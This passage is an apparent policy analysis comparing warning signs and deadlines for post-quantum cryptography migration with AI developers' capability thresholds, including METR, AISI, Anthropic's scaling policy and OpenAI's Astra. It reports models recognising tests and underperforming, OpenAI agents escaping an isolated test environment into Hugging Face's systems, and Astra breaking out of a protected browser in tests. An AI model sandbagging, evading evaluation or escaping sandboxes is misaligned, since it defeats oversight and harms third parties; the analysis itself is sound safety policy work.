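The most detailed sceptical case is a16z crypto's *Quantum computing and blockchains*, which seems to date from December 2025. It argues that a CRQC in the 2020s is highly unlikely and that public progress does not support expecting one within five years. Its main point is that, whatever their machines' qubit counts, nobody had shown more than a handful of logical qubits working together through a long calculation, and an attack needs over a thousand. Hurrying also has drawbacks. The new signatures are at least 40 times larger than the ones they would replace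 in the most common scheme. The code behind them is also immature, so ordinary bugs may be a greater danger than quantum computers for years to come. The firm invests in blockchain companies, which would face some of these problems.

The 2026 papers made part of this outdated. The article put the requirement at hundreds of thousands to millions of physical qubits. Google's estimate is still in that range, but Oratomic's is far below it. The article's point about hardware has held up better. In May 2026, Physics World's *New findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers* still described existing machines as too small and error-prone to defeat today's encryption. The cryptographer Jean-Philippe Aumasson (2026) objects that Oratomic has a theoretical design but no hardware, and that the experiment with 6,100 atoms had neither entanglement nor error correction. He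 is right about that experiment, though the work with up to 500 atoms did include error correction. He expects no CRQC before 2036.

The public evidence favours the sceptics, and on that evidence a CRQC by 2030 would be a surprise. But their case relies on public progress being a good guide to how close a CRQC is, and there are fair reasons to think it will become a worse one. The two sides also disagree less about what to do than they seem to. a16z crypto wants post-quantum encryption deployed immediately wherever data must stay secret for a long time, because attackers can collect encrypted data now and decrypt it later. It would wait only on signatures. Schneier (2026), a security expert, doesn't expect a useful quantum computer anywhere near 2029, but he welcomed Google's target of that year because he thinks the ability to change cryptographic methods easily is always worth having.

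### Do AI evaluations give notice?

AI has no single number like the qubit count. The closest measure is METR's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that a model can complete half the time. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a time horizon of under four hours. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its running chart, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

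In nine months, the best models went from the middle of the range of task lengths METR can measure to the end of it. METR can tell that a model has passed 16 hours but not by how much. If a developer had set a threshold at 40 hours, nobody could check whether a model had reached it until METR or someone else had written longer tasks and paid skilled people to spend a week on each. This delay is likely to recur, since longer tasks take longer to prepare and models keep improving in the meantime.

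Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimates how quickly they are getting better at cyber attacks, and new models have repeatedly beaten the trend it had drawn from older ones. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), AISI also calculated from METR's data that time horizons were doubling about every four months on a stricter measure, which requires a model to succeed 80% of the time.

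A developer that underestimates how fast a capability is growing will have less warning than it expects. If it assumes the capability doubles every eight months and sets its trigger at a quarter of the danger level, it expects 16 months of warning. If the capability doubles every four months instead, it has only eight. AISI's forecasts have been useful for showing the direction of the trend, but a developer that planned its safeguards around them would probably have started too late.

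The best evidence on biological weapons comes from a slower kind of test. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted harmless laboratory tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic code. One group could use AI models and the other had only the internet. About 5% of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of the internet-only group, so there was no sign that the models helped people complete the whole process. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks, but these differences could also have been due to chance.

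This is reassuring about the models of mid-2025, and it suggests that their high scores on biology questions overstated how dangerous they were in a novice's hands. But so few people in either group finished that the trial could have missed a moderate benefit. The results also appeared about six months after the trial ended in August 2025, by which time developers had released stronger models. At AISI's rate of doubling, time horizons would almost triple in six months, but they mostly measure software work, not laboratory advice, so they are only a rough guide to how fast such results go out of date. If the trial had found a large effect, the public would have learned of it after the models had been in use for months.

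### Abilities that testers miss

Testers can miss an ability because they used poor prompts or the wrong tools, which evaluators call under-elicitation. Millions of users then have years to find what testers missed in their limited time, so nobody knows in advance how large a buffer to leave.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, for example by refusing a request it would otherwise carry out or by performing worse than it could. Testers can make tests more realistic, or look inside the model for signs that it has noticed the test, but it is hard to be sure that either has worked. Quantum computers don't have this problem, since they can't recognise a test and change their performance in response.

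How much a late discovery matters depends on who holds the model's weights. Suppose a developer tests a model in January, finds nothing alarming and releases it in March. In September, someone finds a way to make it give useful weapons advice. If the developer runs the model on its own computers, it can add a filter that day or withdraw the model. Some harm may already have occurred, but the developer can prevent more.

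If the developer published the weights in March, it can do neither, just as it cannot recall a stolen copy. A warning sign for that model therefore has to appear before the release to be useful. An evaluation at that point has to rule out dangerous capabilities that the model could gain from several years of other people's improvements, and no current test can do that.

### Comparing the signs

| Sign | Who can see it | Likely notice | How it has erred |
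|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates of the quantum computer needed | Anyone, while researchers publish | Years, but with no date attached | Overstated the machine needed, so any alarm would have come late |
| Small quantum demonstrations | Anyone | Unclear | False alarms from flawed claims, and false comfort from slow progress |
| First key beyond ordinary computers | The owner, unless it makes an announcement | Perhaps months | No cases yet |
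| AI question sets | Developers first, then the public | Months | Seem to have overstated the danger from novices in 2025 |
| AI capability trends | The public, once testers publish | Months | Repeatedly too slow for cyber attacks |
| Laboratory trials with AI | The researchers, then the public | None for models already in use | May have missed a moderate effect |

Nobody can turn the last column into error rates. No CRQC has arrived, so nobody has been able to check a quantum warning sign against the event it is supposed to predict. Forecasts of the date have so far erred towards false alarm. Valsorda recalls the old joke that quantum computers have been ten years away for thirty years. Estimates of the machine needed have erred towards false reassurance. AI testers get feedback more often, because new models appear every few months, but most of it concerns test scores, not real attacks.

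Outsiders can follow the early progress of quantum computers better than the final steps. With AI, the developer sees a new capability first, often while the model is still in training, and outsiders can usually test it only after release. A government that wants more warning about quantum computers needs intelligence on other countries' laboratories. It could get some extra warning about AI by requiring developers at home to share their test results before release.

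For encryption, the signs that would convince almost everyone are likely to come only months before the danger, but the migration takes years. A trigger would therefore have to be based on earlier, vaguer signs, such as working error correction and falling estimates. Those had appeared by the spring of 2026, so a sensible trigger would have fired by then, and the agency would still have needed to set a deadline for finishing the work.

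## Do organisations meet fixed dates?

Governments and companies have set fixed dates for retiring weak cryptography before, with mixed results. Two well-documented cases are SHA-1, once a standard part of digital signatures, and TLS 1.0, a 1999 version of the protocol that secures web connections.

SHA-1 turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, and a digital signature covers the fingerprint instead of the file. If a forger can make a harmless file and a harmful one with the same fingerprint, known as a collision, a signature on the first is also valid for the second. In 2005 the cryptographers Xiaoyun Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu showed that finding a collision would take much less work than SHA-1's designers had intended. Several deadlines to stop using SHA-1 followed, including some for certificate authorities, the companies that sign websites' certificates.

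| Deadline | First date | Outcome | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US agencies stop signing with SHA-1 | End of 2010 | Moved to the end of 2013 | Mostly the agencies themselves |
| Certificate authorities stop issuing SHA-1 certificates | 1 January 2016 | Held, with a few exceptions | Browser makers |
| Browsers reject SHA-1 certificates | 1 January 2017 | Took effect between January and May 2017 | Browser makers |
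| Card industry drops TLS 1.0 | 30 June 2016 | Moved to 30 June 2018 | Card companies and banks |

NIST set the first of these dates in 2006. In January 2011, just after it had passed, NIST let agencies keep using SHA-1 for three more years if they accepted the risk, apparently because agencies and their suppliers weren't ready. In February 2014, after the later date had also passed, the internet-monitoring company Netcraft reported that NIST's own website was using a SHA-1 certificate issued the month before.

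Browser makers had a stronger means of enforcement, because they could show visitors a warning instead of the website. In November 2013, Microsoft announced its 2016 and 2017 deadlines for SHA-1 certificates. From late 2014, Google's Chrome displayed a lower security rating for sites whose SHA-1 certificates expired after the 2017 cut-off, which gave their owners a reason to act two years early.

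In October 2015 Marc Stevens, Pierre Karpman and Thomas Peyrin broke a central component of SHA-1. They estimated that a full collision would cost between $75,000 and $120,000 in rented computing, less than experts had expected, and urged the industry to abandon SHA-1 sooner. Some certificate authorities had just proposed issuing SHA-1 certificates for another year, and the new evidence helped persuade them to withdraw the proposal. Mozilla, Microsoft and Google each considered bringing forward the date for rejecting the certificates to mid-2016, but none of them did.

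Old equipment was one obstacle. Facebook estimated in late 2015 that 3 to 7% of browsers in use could not handle SHA-1's replacement. In early 2016 Mozilla agreed to an exception for the payment company Worldpay, which had more than 10,000 card terminals that still needed SHA-1 certificates.

Chrome began rejecting SHA-1 certificates in January 2017. Researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI published the first SHA-1 collision on 23 February, about four weeks later. The web had more protection than those four weeks, because forging a certificate would have been harder than producing a collision, and certificate authorities had mostly stopped signing with SHA-1 a year before. But the margin was still small for a migration that had begun with a warning in 2005.

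The card industry allowed much less time. In April 2015 the PCI Security Standards Council, which the big card companies founded, gave merchants 14 months to stop relying on TLS 1.0. That December it added two years. Its general manager, Stephen Orfei, said the technical change was simple but merchants, processors and banks had run into business problems. He said the council did not want shops to turn customers away. Meanwhile, new systems could not use TLS 1.0, and companies with old ones needed a written migration plan. The 2018 deadline held, except for card terminals that known attacks didn't affect.

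In both cases where the date moved, the people who set it seem to have underestimated how long old equipment would stay in use. Card companies and banks could penalise a merchant for being late, but they also earned money from its sales, so they had a reason to be patient. The browser makers' dates held better because a few companies controlled the software and could cut off everyone else.

### What large vendors did without a mandate

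A few companies are also responsible for most of the progress on post-quantum encryption. In March 2024 Cloudflare reported that just under 2% of connections to its network used post-quantum key exchange, the step NIST calls key establishment. In October 2025 it reported that more than half of the web traffic people sent to its network did. The share has probably risen since, as people replace old phones and browsers.

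No government had ordered the public to adopt post-quantum encryption. Cloudflare switched on an early version for its customers' websites in 2022, and Google made an early version the default in desktop Chrome in April 2024, four months before NIST published its final standards. Apple followed with its 2025 phone software. People with updated phones who visited a site that used Cloudflare then used the new encryption, though neither they nor the site's owner had decided to migrate.

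Government work still contributed, since the companies adopted a method that NIST had selected. NSA had also asked browsers and web servers to favour the new methods by 2025, though only for national security systems. But adoption was probably fast mainly because the same few companies control both ends of so many connections. Cloudflare's figure covers only connections between visitors and its own network, not the links behind a website or a bank's internal systems.

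Post-quantum signatures are far behind. In late 2025 the certificate authorities that major browsers trust were not yet issuing post-quantum certificates, so effectively no ordinary web traffic used them. Google and Cloudflare couldn't solve this with a software update alone, because the industry still had to agree on a format.

Google also set its own deadline of 2029 for finishing its migration. In MeriTalk's *Experts Urge Federal Agencies to Move Faster on Quantum Defenses*, Eugenia Lostri, a security policy analyst at Google, attributes the date to how long past transitions took and to rapid progress in quantum computing.

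### What federal agencies did with one

Besides the 2035 goal, US agencies had to list their vulnerable systems every year, with the first lists due on 4 May 2023. A month later, FedScoop's *Are federal agencies' post-quantum cryptography preparations on track?* reported that it was not clear how well all of the agencies were keeping up.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, later examined 24 of the largest. GAO's *Quantum Computing* (2026) checked whether they had listed their vulnerable systems, worked out the funding they needed and tested the new cryptography. None had fully done all three. Biometric Update's *GAO finds US agencies unprepared for quantum threats to digital identity* gives the breakdown:

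| Step | Fully done | Partly done | Not done |
|---|---|---|---|
| List vulnerable systems in order of priority | 1 | 22 | 1 |
| Work out the funding needed | 0 | 21 | 3 |
| Test post-quantum cryptography | 0 | 1 | 23 |

The one agency with any credit for testing had only looked into which vendors' products it might test. Most of the lists left out some of the agency's most important systems, even though it was supposed to find those first.

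These results describe the period before the White House moved the priority date to 2030. FedScoop's *Work needed to fortify systems against quantum threats, watchdog says* reports that the audit ran from February 2024 to September 2025. Agencies should have submitted three yearly lists by the end of it. They may have improved since. GAO kept its first version confidential and published the findings only on 6 October 2026, so the public couldn't have known before then how far behind agencies were.

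Part of the explanation is the size of the job. One department told GAO that its unclassified systems support more than 4 million devices, physical or virtual. The agencies also lacked expertise and money. MeriTalk's *GAO* reports that 18 of the 24 said they had neither the expertise nor a plan to acquire it. In FedTech (2026), Bill Newhouse of NIST said that the order to list systems came with no new funding, and Stephen Hunt of the software vendor HCLSoftware said that agencies treat the lists as compliance projects to complete and then shelve. If Hunt is right, some agencies met the yearly date without getting any closer to migrating.

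Nobody knows what the full migration will cost. OMB (2024) gave Congress a rough estimate, which GovCIO's *Agencies Go Beyond Planning as Post-Quantum Deadlines Near* reports as $7.1 billion from 2025 to 2035. The estimate covers only priority systems, excludes national security systems, and includes a good deal of spending on replacing old equipment. OMB attached "a high level of uncertainty" to the figure, according to The Quantum Insider's *GAO Warns of Quantum Threat to U.S. Cybersecurity* (2024). OMB based it on agencies' own assessments, and the 21 agencies that had made one admitted to GAO that their figures were not fully accurate.

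Even so, the estimate is small compared with the government's budget for information technology. ExecutiveGov's *Acting Federal CISO Michael Duffy Sets 4 Cyber Priorities* (2026) reports that the White House has proposed $76 billion for civilian information technology in the 2027 financial year. Spread over ten years, the estimate comes to about $0.7 billion a year, or roughly 1% of that amount. If agencies had to spend the same total in the five years from 2027 to 2031, the annual share would be about 2%.

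Congress had not provided dedicated funding by October 2026, according to Jordan Kenyon of the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton. In MeriTalk's *Booz Allen's Dr. Jordan Kenyon*, she warns that the whole government will find it hard to meet the deadlines without that money. Her firm would benefit from such funding, but her concern is reasonable. The first deadline led to lists and cost estimates, most of them incomplete, and there was little sign of the budget that was supposed to follow.

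### Did agencies file their plans?

Public information doesn't show whether the agencies submitted their migration plans by 22 October 2026. Vought told them to email the plans to OMB, so outsiders can't count them, and by early December there seemed to be no official statement on how many had arrived. Only one of the 24 agencies had a complete list of its vulnerable systems a year earlier, so many of the plans probably had large gaps, even if every agency filed on time.

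Vought's memorandum led to some quick action. It gave the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, 60 days to set up a working group on digital identity and access. The Quantum Insider's *GSA Outlines Transition to Quantum-Resistant Technology* reports that the group first met on 12 August, 11 days early, with 40 participants from 17 agencies. The council of federal security chiefs also started a group to coordinate the migration. Forming a group is much easier than replacing equipment, so these early successes are weak evidence that agencies will meet the 2030 deadline.

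GSA may have more influence through its list of approved products. Agencies must buy equipment that controls entry to buildings from that list, so manufacturers have to pass GSA's tests to sell to them. In August, however, GSA (2026) said its laboratory was only starting to include quantum-resistant methods in those tests.

### Is anyone ready for January 2027?

NSA's purchasing rule for national security systems has a similar advantage, because it applies to future government purchases. Its start date had not moved as of 2 December 2026, when NSA published an advisory urging faster work (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). But 30 days before the rule was due to start, NSA was still asking for basic preparation. The immediate actions it called for included finding vulnerable cryptography and writing the new requirements into technology orders (Infosecurity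 Magazine, *NSA Calls for "Immediate" Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*).

The Defense Department, the largest buyer affected, was also late with its instructions. It published a strategy in June, but on 16 November a senior official said only that the implementation plan would appear soon, according to MeriTalk's *DOD CIO to Release Implementation Plan for PQC Strategy Soon*.

Vendors also face a queue. Many cryptographic products need government validation, which takes around 18 months or longer according to *US Federal PQC Mandate After June 2026*, a guide on a consultant's website. At that pace, a vendor would have had to submit a product by July 2025 to have it validated when the rule took effect, and would have to submit one by mid-2029 to be ready for the 2030 deadline. The White House has told NIST to speed up the process, but according to the guide, this had not yet shortened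 the queue.

There is no public count of compliant products, so it is too early to say whether the rule will work. The number of exceptions NSA grants in 2027 will be a better test than whether the start date holds, because NSA could keep the date and still exempt most purchases.

### Do distant dates invite delay?

The GAO audit found that only five of the 24 agencies used automated tools to find their vulnerable cryptography. Officials at 15 agencies either considered it "too early" for such tools or wanted CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, to recommend some first. The 2035 goal made waiting easy to justify, even though a 10-year migration would already have to be under way to finish by then.

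Organisations without a binding date have not done much better. *The quantum deadline is unclear. The need to prepare isn't*, a TechRadar article by the head of the networking company ZeroTier, argues that security chiefs had little incentive to prepare while nobody could say when the threat would arrive. It cites a 2025 IBM index in which the average organisation scored 25 out of 100 for readiness. Both companies sell products or services in this area, and the score depends on what the index's designers chose to count. Still, a distant deadline can hardly explain inaction among organisations that had none.

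Moving the date closer would not by itself give an agency cryptographers or money. In the earlier migrations, an intermediate step that somebody could check helped. Certificate authorities had to stop issuing SHA-1 certificates a year before browsers rejected them, and the card industry barred new systems from using TLS 1.0 while it gave old ones more time. Both rules kept the problem from growing in the meantime, and the January 2027 rule has the same purpose. The yearly lists were also an intermediate step, but 23 of the 24 agencies had no documented process for keeping theirs up to date and were still able to continue as before.

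### Do near dates cause faulty work?

Mozilla had a small failure of this kind in January 2016. Firefox began rejecting newly issued SHA-1 certificates as planned, but some antivirus programs and office security devices created new SHA-1 certificates to inspect web traffic. Users of these products could no longer reach most secure websites, and Mozilla withdrew the change within days. The wider cut-off was still a year away, so Mozilla had time to find a better way to carry it out.

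Post-quantum encryption ran into similar trouble when Google switched it on in Chrome in 2024. Some connections failed because older servers and network equipment could not handle the larger opening message. Administrators could turn the feature off while vendors fixed their products. Google had no external deadline, so haste was not the cause. Faults like these are likely in any large migration, and a near deadline is dangerous mainly because it leaves less time to find them.

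Federal agencies have done little to find out which of their systems could fail when they migrate to post-quantum cryptography (PQC). FedScoop's November opinion piece *Federal agencies should take these steps before migrating to PQC* warns that agencies may assume an old device will accept a larger certificate, or that changing one component will leave connected systems working. If they first test these assumptions in 2030, they may have to choose between an outage and a missed deadline. The card industry's experience suggests that many would miss the deadline. There is little evidence yet of damage from rushed post-quantum work in government, partly because agencies have deployed so little.

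A near date also increases the risk of committing to a method that later turns out to be weak. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased version of its Claude model had found a new approach to some of the mathematics behind two of NIST's first three post-quantum standards, one for key establishment and one for signatures. Both standards rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Anthropic said the approach did not break either standard in practice, but that the company was "somewhat less confident" in the standards' mathematics over the long run.

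Outside experts were mostly reassuring. The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* reports that Christopher Peikert of the University of Michigan saw no improved attack on the standards themselves. Daniele Micciancio of the University of California, San Diego, warned against stopping the migration, because organisations would then keep using RSA and similar methods, which a much smaller quantum computer could break. Others recommended using several methods together.

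Officials also chose to speed up. NSA cited the AI findings as a reason for urgency and told buyers to make sure new equipment has enough memory and processing power for future changes of method. Richard Horne, chief executive of Britain's NCSC, urged organisations with sensitive data or critical systems to move faster, but still recommended "a measured approach" for most users.

The damage from a broken standard would depend on what an organisation can switch to. Civilian agencies may sign with NIST's third standard, which doesn't use lattices, though its signatures are larger and slower to produce. NSA excludes that standard from national security systems and approves other lattice-free signatures mainly for software and firmware. If someone broke the lattice methods, the operators of those systems, who have the strictest deadlines, would have to wait for NSA to approve a replacement for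 most other uses.

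## Do AI developers act when a threshold is reached?

Since May 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have both tightened their protections because a model had reached, or might have reached, one of their thresholds. They usually acted before they were sure. It is harder to tell whether they would have delayed releasing a model for months if the protections had not been ready.

### Anthropic and Claude Opus 4

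Anthropic groups its protections into AI Safety Levels. Until May 2025 it ran every model at level 2 (ASL-2), which meant training the model to refuse weapons requests and guarding the weights against opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 should also stop sophisticated non-state attackers.

Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that the company had to apply ASL-3 protections to any model that had reached its weapons threshold, or that it had not shown to be sufficiently far below that threshold. Anthropic adopted this rule in October 2024, when it stopped relying on a fixed set of tests.

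When Anthropic was ready to release Claude Opus 4, it had not established that the model needed ASL-3, but it couldn't show that the model was safely below the threshold. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a forum post from launch day, cites a TIME report that evaluators thought the model might be able to help novices build biological weapons.

Anthropic announced the new protections on 22 May, according to Crouse's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (2025). They included a filter on dangerous content and a limit on outgoing data, which makes it harder to copy a whole set of weights. The protections were ready for the launch because Anthropic had started early. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the company began the work when its newest model was Claude Sonnet 3.7, which didn't yet need them.

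### OpenAI's first High ratings

A model meets OpenAI's threshold for a High rating in biology if it gives meaningful help to someone with basic technical training who wants to create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI measures that help against the tools available in 2021, so the standard doesn't slip as people get used to better models. OpenAI must start work on safeguards once a model seems likely to cross the threshold, even without a formal finding.

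In June 2025 OpenAI said its models were approaching a High rating in biology and described how it was strengthening its safeguards. In July, as a precaution, it gave that rating to ChatGPT agent, a version of its assistant that can carry out tasks online.

OpenAI handled cybersecurity similarly. In *Strengthening cyber resilience*, published after its November 2025 model, it said it was planning as though each new model could reach High. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as the first to reach that level, again as a precaution. The rating did not visibly delay a release in either case.

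### Astra

OpenAI's first Critical rating was a harder test because the rules for that level also apply to models still in development. OpenAI had promised to stop developing a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

On the night of 6 August 2026, after a few days of test results, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out a Critical rating in cybersecurity for Astra. The next day it announced this and said it was pausing any internal work with Astra that did not meet new security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access. It also began monitoring every use of Astra in which the model could take actions.

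OpenAI did not stop all development. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reports that some training and testing of Astra met the new rules, while a significant number of other jobs were still on hold. This was arguably within the framework, because OpenAI had not yet formally rated Astra as Critical. For a model that might be Critical, the framework requires extra protections during development, but not a halt.

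The formal rating came on 1 September, 25 days after the warning. By then OpenAI had stronger evidence. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model rated High, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary account.

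In the same announcement, OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into helping with cyber attacks, compared with 59% for Sol. Astra did not refuse about one request in twelve, though OpenAI also uses filters and monitors accounts.

The rollout began on 3 September, and only a small group of testers had access to the advanced cyber features at first. OpenAI warned that the safeguards might slow or stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity, by mistaking it for misuse (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026).

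On 28 August, OpenAI restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra, four days before it formally rated Astra Critical. By the time of the rating, OpenAI had already decided that the new safeguards were adequate, so the promised halt never applied to a model rated Critical. OpenAI may simply have prepared well. But it also chose when to make the rating formal, and outsiders can't tell how much the state of the safeguards influenced that choice.

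In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but it was still using the April 2025 version when it gave its next Critical rating in October.

That model was GPT-6.1 Terra. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reported on 27 October that OpenAI had released it widely, with the protections built for Astra, at half the price of the previous Terra. OpenAI says Terra matches Astra on one benchmark of professional tasks at a tenth of the price per token (a small chunk of text). Eight weeks after the first Critical rating, OpenAI was selling a model at the same level cheaply for everyday work like processing invoices.

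Reusing the safeguards is consistent with the framework, and a developer that has already built safeguards has no reason to delay the next model that needs them. But Terra was released widely, so many more people can now look for ways around those safeguards.

### Does acting under doubt show that triggers work?

Developers have acted on capability triggers even when the evidence was inconclusive. This happened with Opus 4, with OpenAI's first High ratings in biology and cybersecurity, and with Astra in early August. These cases are the best evidence that triggers can work, despite the common worry that a developer can always avoid acting by calling the evidence inconclusive. They also suggest that a rule can be useful even if nobody can say exactly when a model crosses the threshold.

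Acting on the suspicion that a threshold has been reached adds warning time, as a larger buffer does. The added time is however long the developer would have spent settling the question. For Astra this was 25 days, which was enough to add network controls and monitoring but would not have been for security that takes years to build.

The protections in these cases also placed a fairly small burden on the developers. Anthropic says it was able to put ASL-3 in place by itself at a reasonable cost. Astra's protections were a heavier burden for OpenAI. In its August post, OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models, and said that securing its research systems had caused "great cost and delays". Still, the delays that OpenAI disclosed over Astra's capabilities lasted only weeks.

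The public record is also one-sided, because it shows the thresholds that companies declared they had reached but not any they should have declared and didn't. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund describe how a strict policy could discourage a company from declaring that a model has reached a threshold, if doing so would require very burdensome protections or even a pause. Precautionary ratings are reassuring about thresholds where the next step was manageable, but they provide little evidence about thresholds that require more burdensome steps.

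### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic adopted version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped its general promise to pause. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy, whose safety levels implicitly required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind.

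Anthropic's promise always had an exception. In 2023, according to Williams and Freund, the exception applied only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer seemed likely to cause a global catastrophe. From 2024, Anthropic could also lower its protections if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections.

Version 3.0 made this exception the default. Anthropic will adopt stronger protections for future models only if its rivals do or if it has a clear lead. For example, it no longer promises on its own to have security strong enough to stop a state from stealing the weights of more capable models, and now only recommends such security to the industry.

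Besides its main argument, that a careful developer gains nothing by stopping alone, Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider, which Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* quotes. Anthropic also gave reasons that concern the design of triggers:

- Some models had clearly approached a threshold, but the tests could not show whether they had passed it. Anthropic added protections anyway, but its uncertainty made it hard to persuade other companies and governments to act.
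- It had hoped that reaching a threshold would prompt governments to respond. Instead, they had moved slowly and turned their attention to competitiveness.
- The highest levels might need protections that no company can build alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report, which called security against the most capable states "currently not possible".

Anthropic could have kept the promise and defined the higher levels so loosely that it would easily meet them, but it rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. Instead, it withdrew the promise before it had to choose between keeping it and falling behind. It admitted in version 3.0 that the situation it feared, in which it paused while less careful developers carried on, had "not yet arisen".

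Some critics felt misled. The forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, which defends the change, concedes that people could easily have thought the policy was a binding promise and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. One reader replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding and that he should hold the company to it. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outside observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now consider any such promise by an AI company worthless.

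Williams and Freund also disliked the change at first. They worried that Anthropic had become more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. They also pointed out that a pause would have been a credible sign of danger, whereas a report in which the company admits to high risk but justifies a release would attract less attention. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and decided that honesty about this was better than a promise the company wouldn't keep.

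They are probably right about honesty, but their defence shows a weakness of voluntary triggers. If competition makes the promise to delay too hard to keep, a trigger works only for protections that the developer can finish in time. The old promise did have some effect, since Anthropic says its policy prompted it to build the filters it needed for ASL-3.

### Thresholds that changed as models improved

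Anthropic and OpenAI have also rewritten or dropped individual thresholds and the rules attached to them. The changelog in Anthropic's current policy and the change log in OpenAI's framework record most of the following changes:

| Date | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic stops treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive independently as an automatic trigger for stronger protections | Looser |
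| 31 March 2025 | Anthropic drops its promise to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it builds models at the current one | Looser |
| April 2025 | OpenAI stops tracking persuasion under its framework | Looser |
| 14 May 2025 | Anthropic excludes more kinds of insider from the attackers that ASL-3 security has to stop | Looser |
| February 2026 | Anthropic removes the threshold for a model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher | Looser |
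| 26 May 2026 | Anthropic rewrites its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons | Mixed |

On 14 May 2025, eight days before activating ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the range of threats its security standard had to protect against. The standard had previously left out only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. It now left out all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that weapons advice was more likely to leak through a jailbreak that many users could copy than through a stolen model, and that few employees would be able to steal one. The argument is plausible, but Anthropic made it just as the standard was about to apply.

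Removing the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work may matter more. Williams and Freund explain that under the earlier policy, if a model reached that threshold, Anthropic would have had to show how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Version 3.0 has only a much higher threshold for automated research.

The new weapons threshold is harder to classify because it requires more of the model but covers less destructive weapons. The February version applied to a model that could significantly help a team with moderate resources and expert support cause far more damage than Covid-19. Under the May version, the model has to replace one of the few hundred leading specialists that a well-funded team would otherwise need to recruit, but the weapon only has to be about as damaging as Covid-19.

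OpenAI said it dropped persuasion because it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm, which involves thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz found this unconvincing. The original framework had a Critical threshold for content persuasive enough to get almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests, and it is easy to imagine such a model doing enormous damage.

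Companies have also made some rules stricter. Anthropic's burden of proof from October 2024 is one example, and without it Opus 4 might have launched under weaker protections. In February 2026 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could sabotage the company's own work. Developers need to be able to correct thresholds they wrote with little evidence, and nothing in the table proves that a company moved a threshold to avoid its consequences. But revising a threshold shortly before a model reaches it is an easier way to avoid those consequences than breaking a promise.

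### What caused the pauses of 2026?

In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym, OpenAI's agents broke out of their isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Several of OpenAI's pauses that year followed this incident, and others followed a later incident or a poor test result.

| What stopped | When | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
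| OpenAI's research runs that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet | July | The Hugging Face break-in |
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on models meant for release, for two weeks | Disclosed 18 August | Mostly the break-in |
| OpenAI's work with Astra that failed the new security rules | From 7 August | A possible Critical rating |
| OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August | Both the break-in and the possible rating |
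| OpenAI's training and testing of its most capable models | September | Security incidents |
| OpenAI's release of GPT-6.1 Astra | September | A poor result in an alignment test |
| Anthropic's first stage of training for new advanced models, for six weeks | Reported by December | Not an incident, according to Anthropic |

In August, OpenAI said it was slowing down because of both the break-in and Astra's possible Critical rating. In September, it described the two-week pause as a response to the break-in, so the break-in was probably the more important cause.

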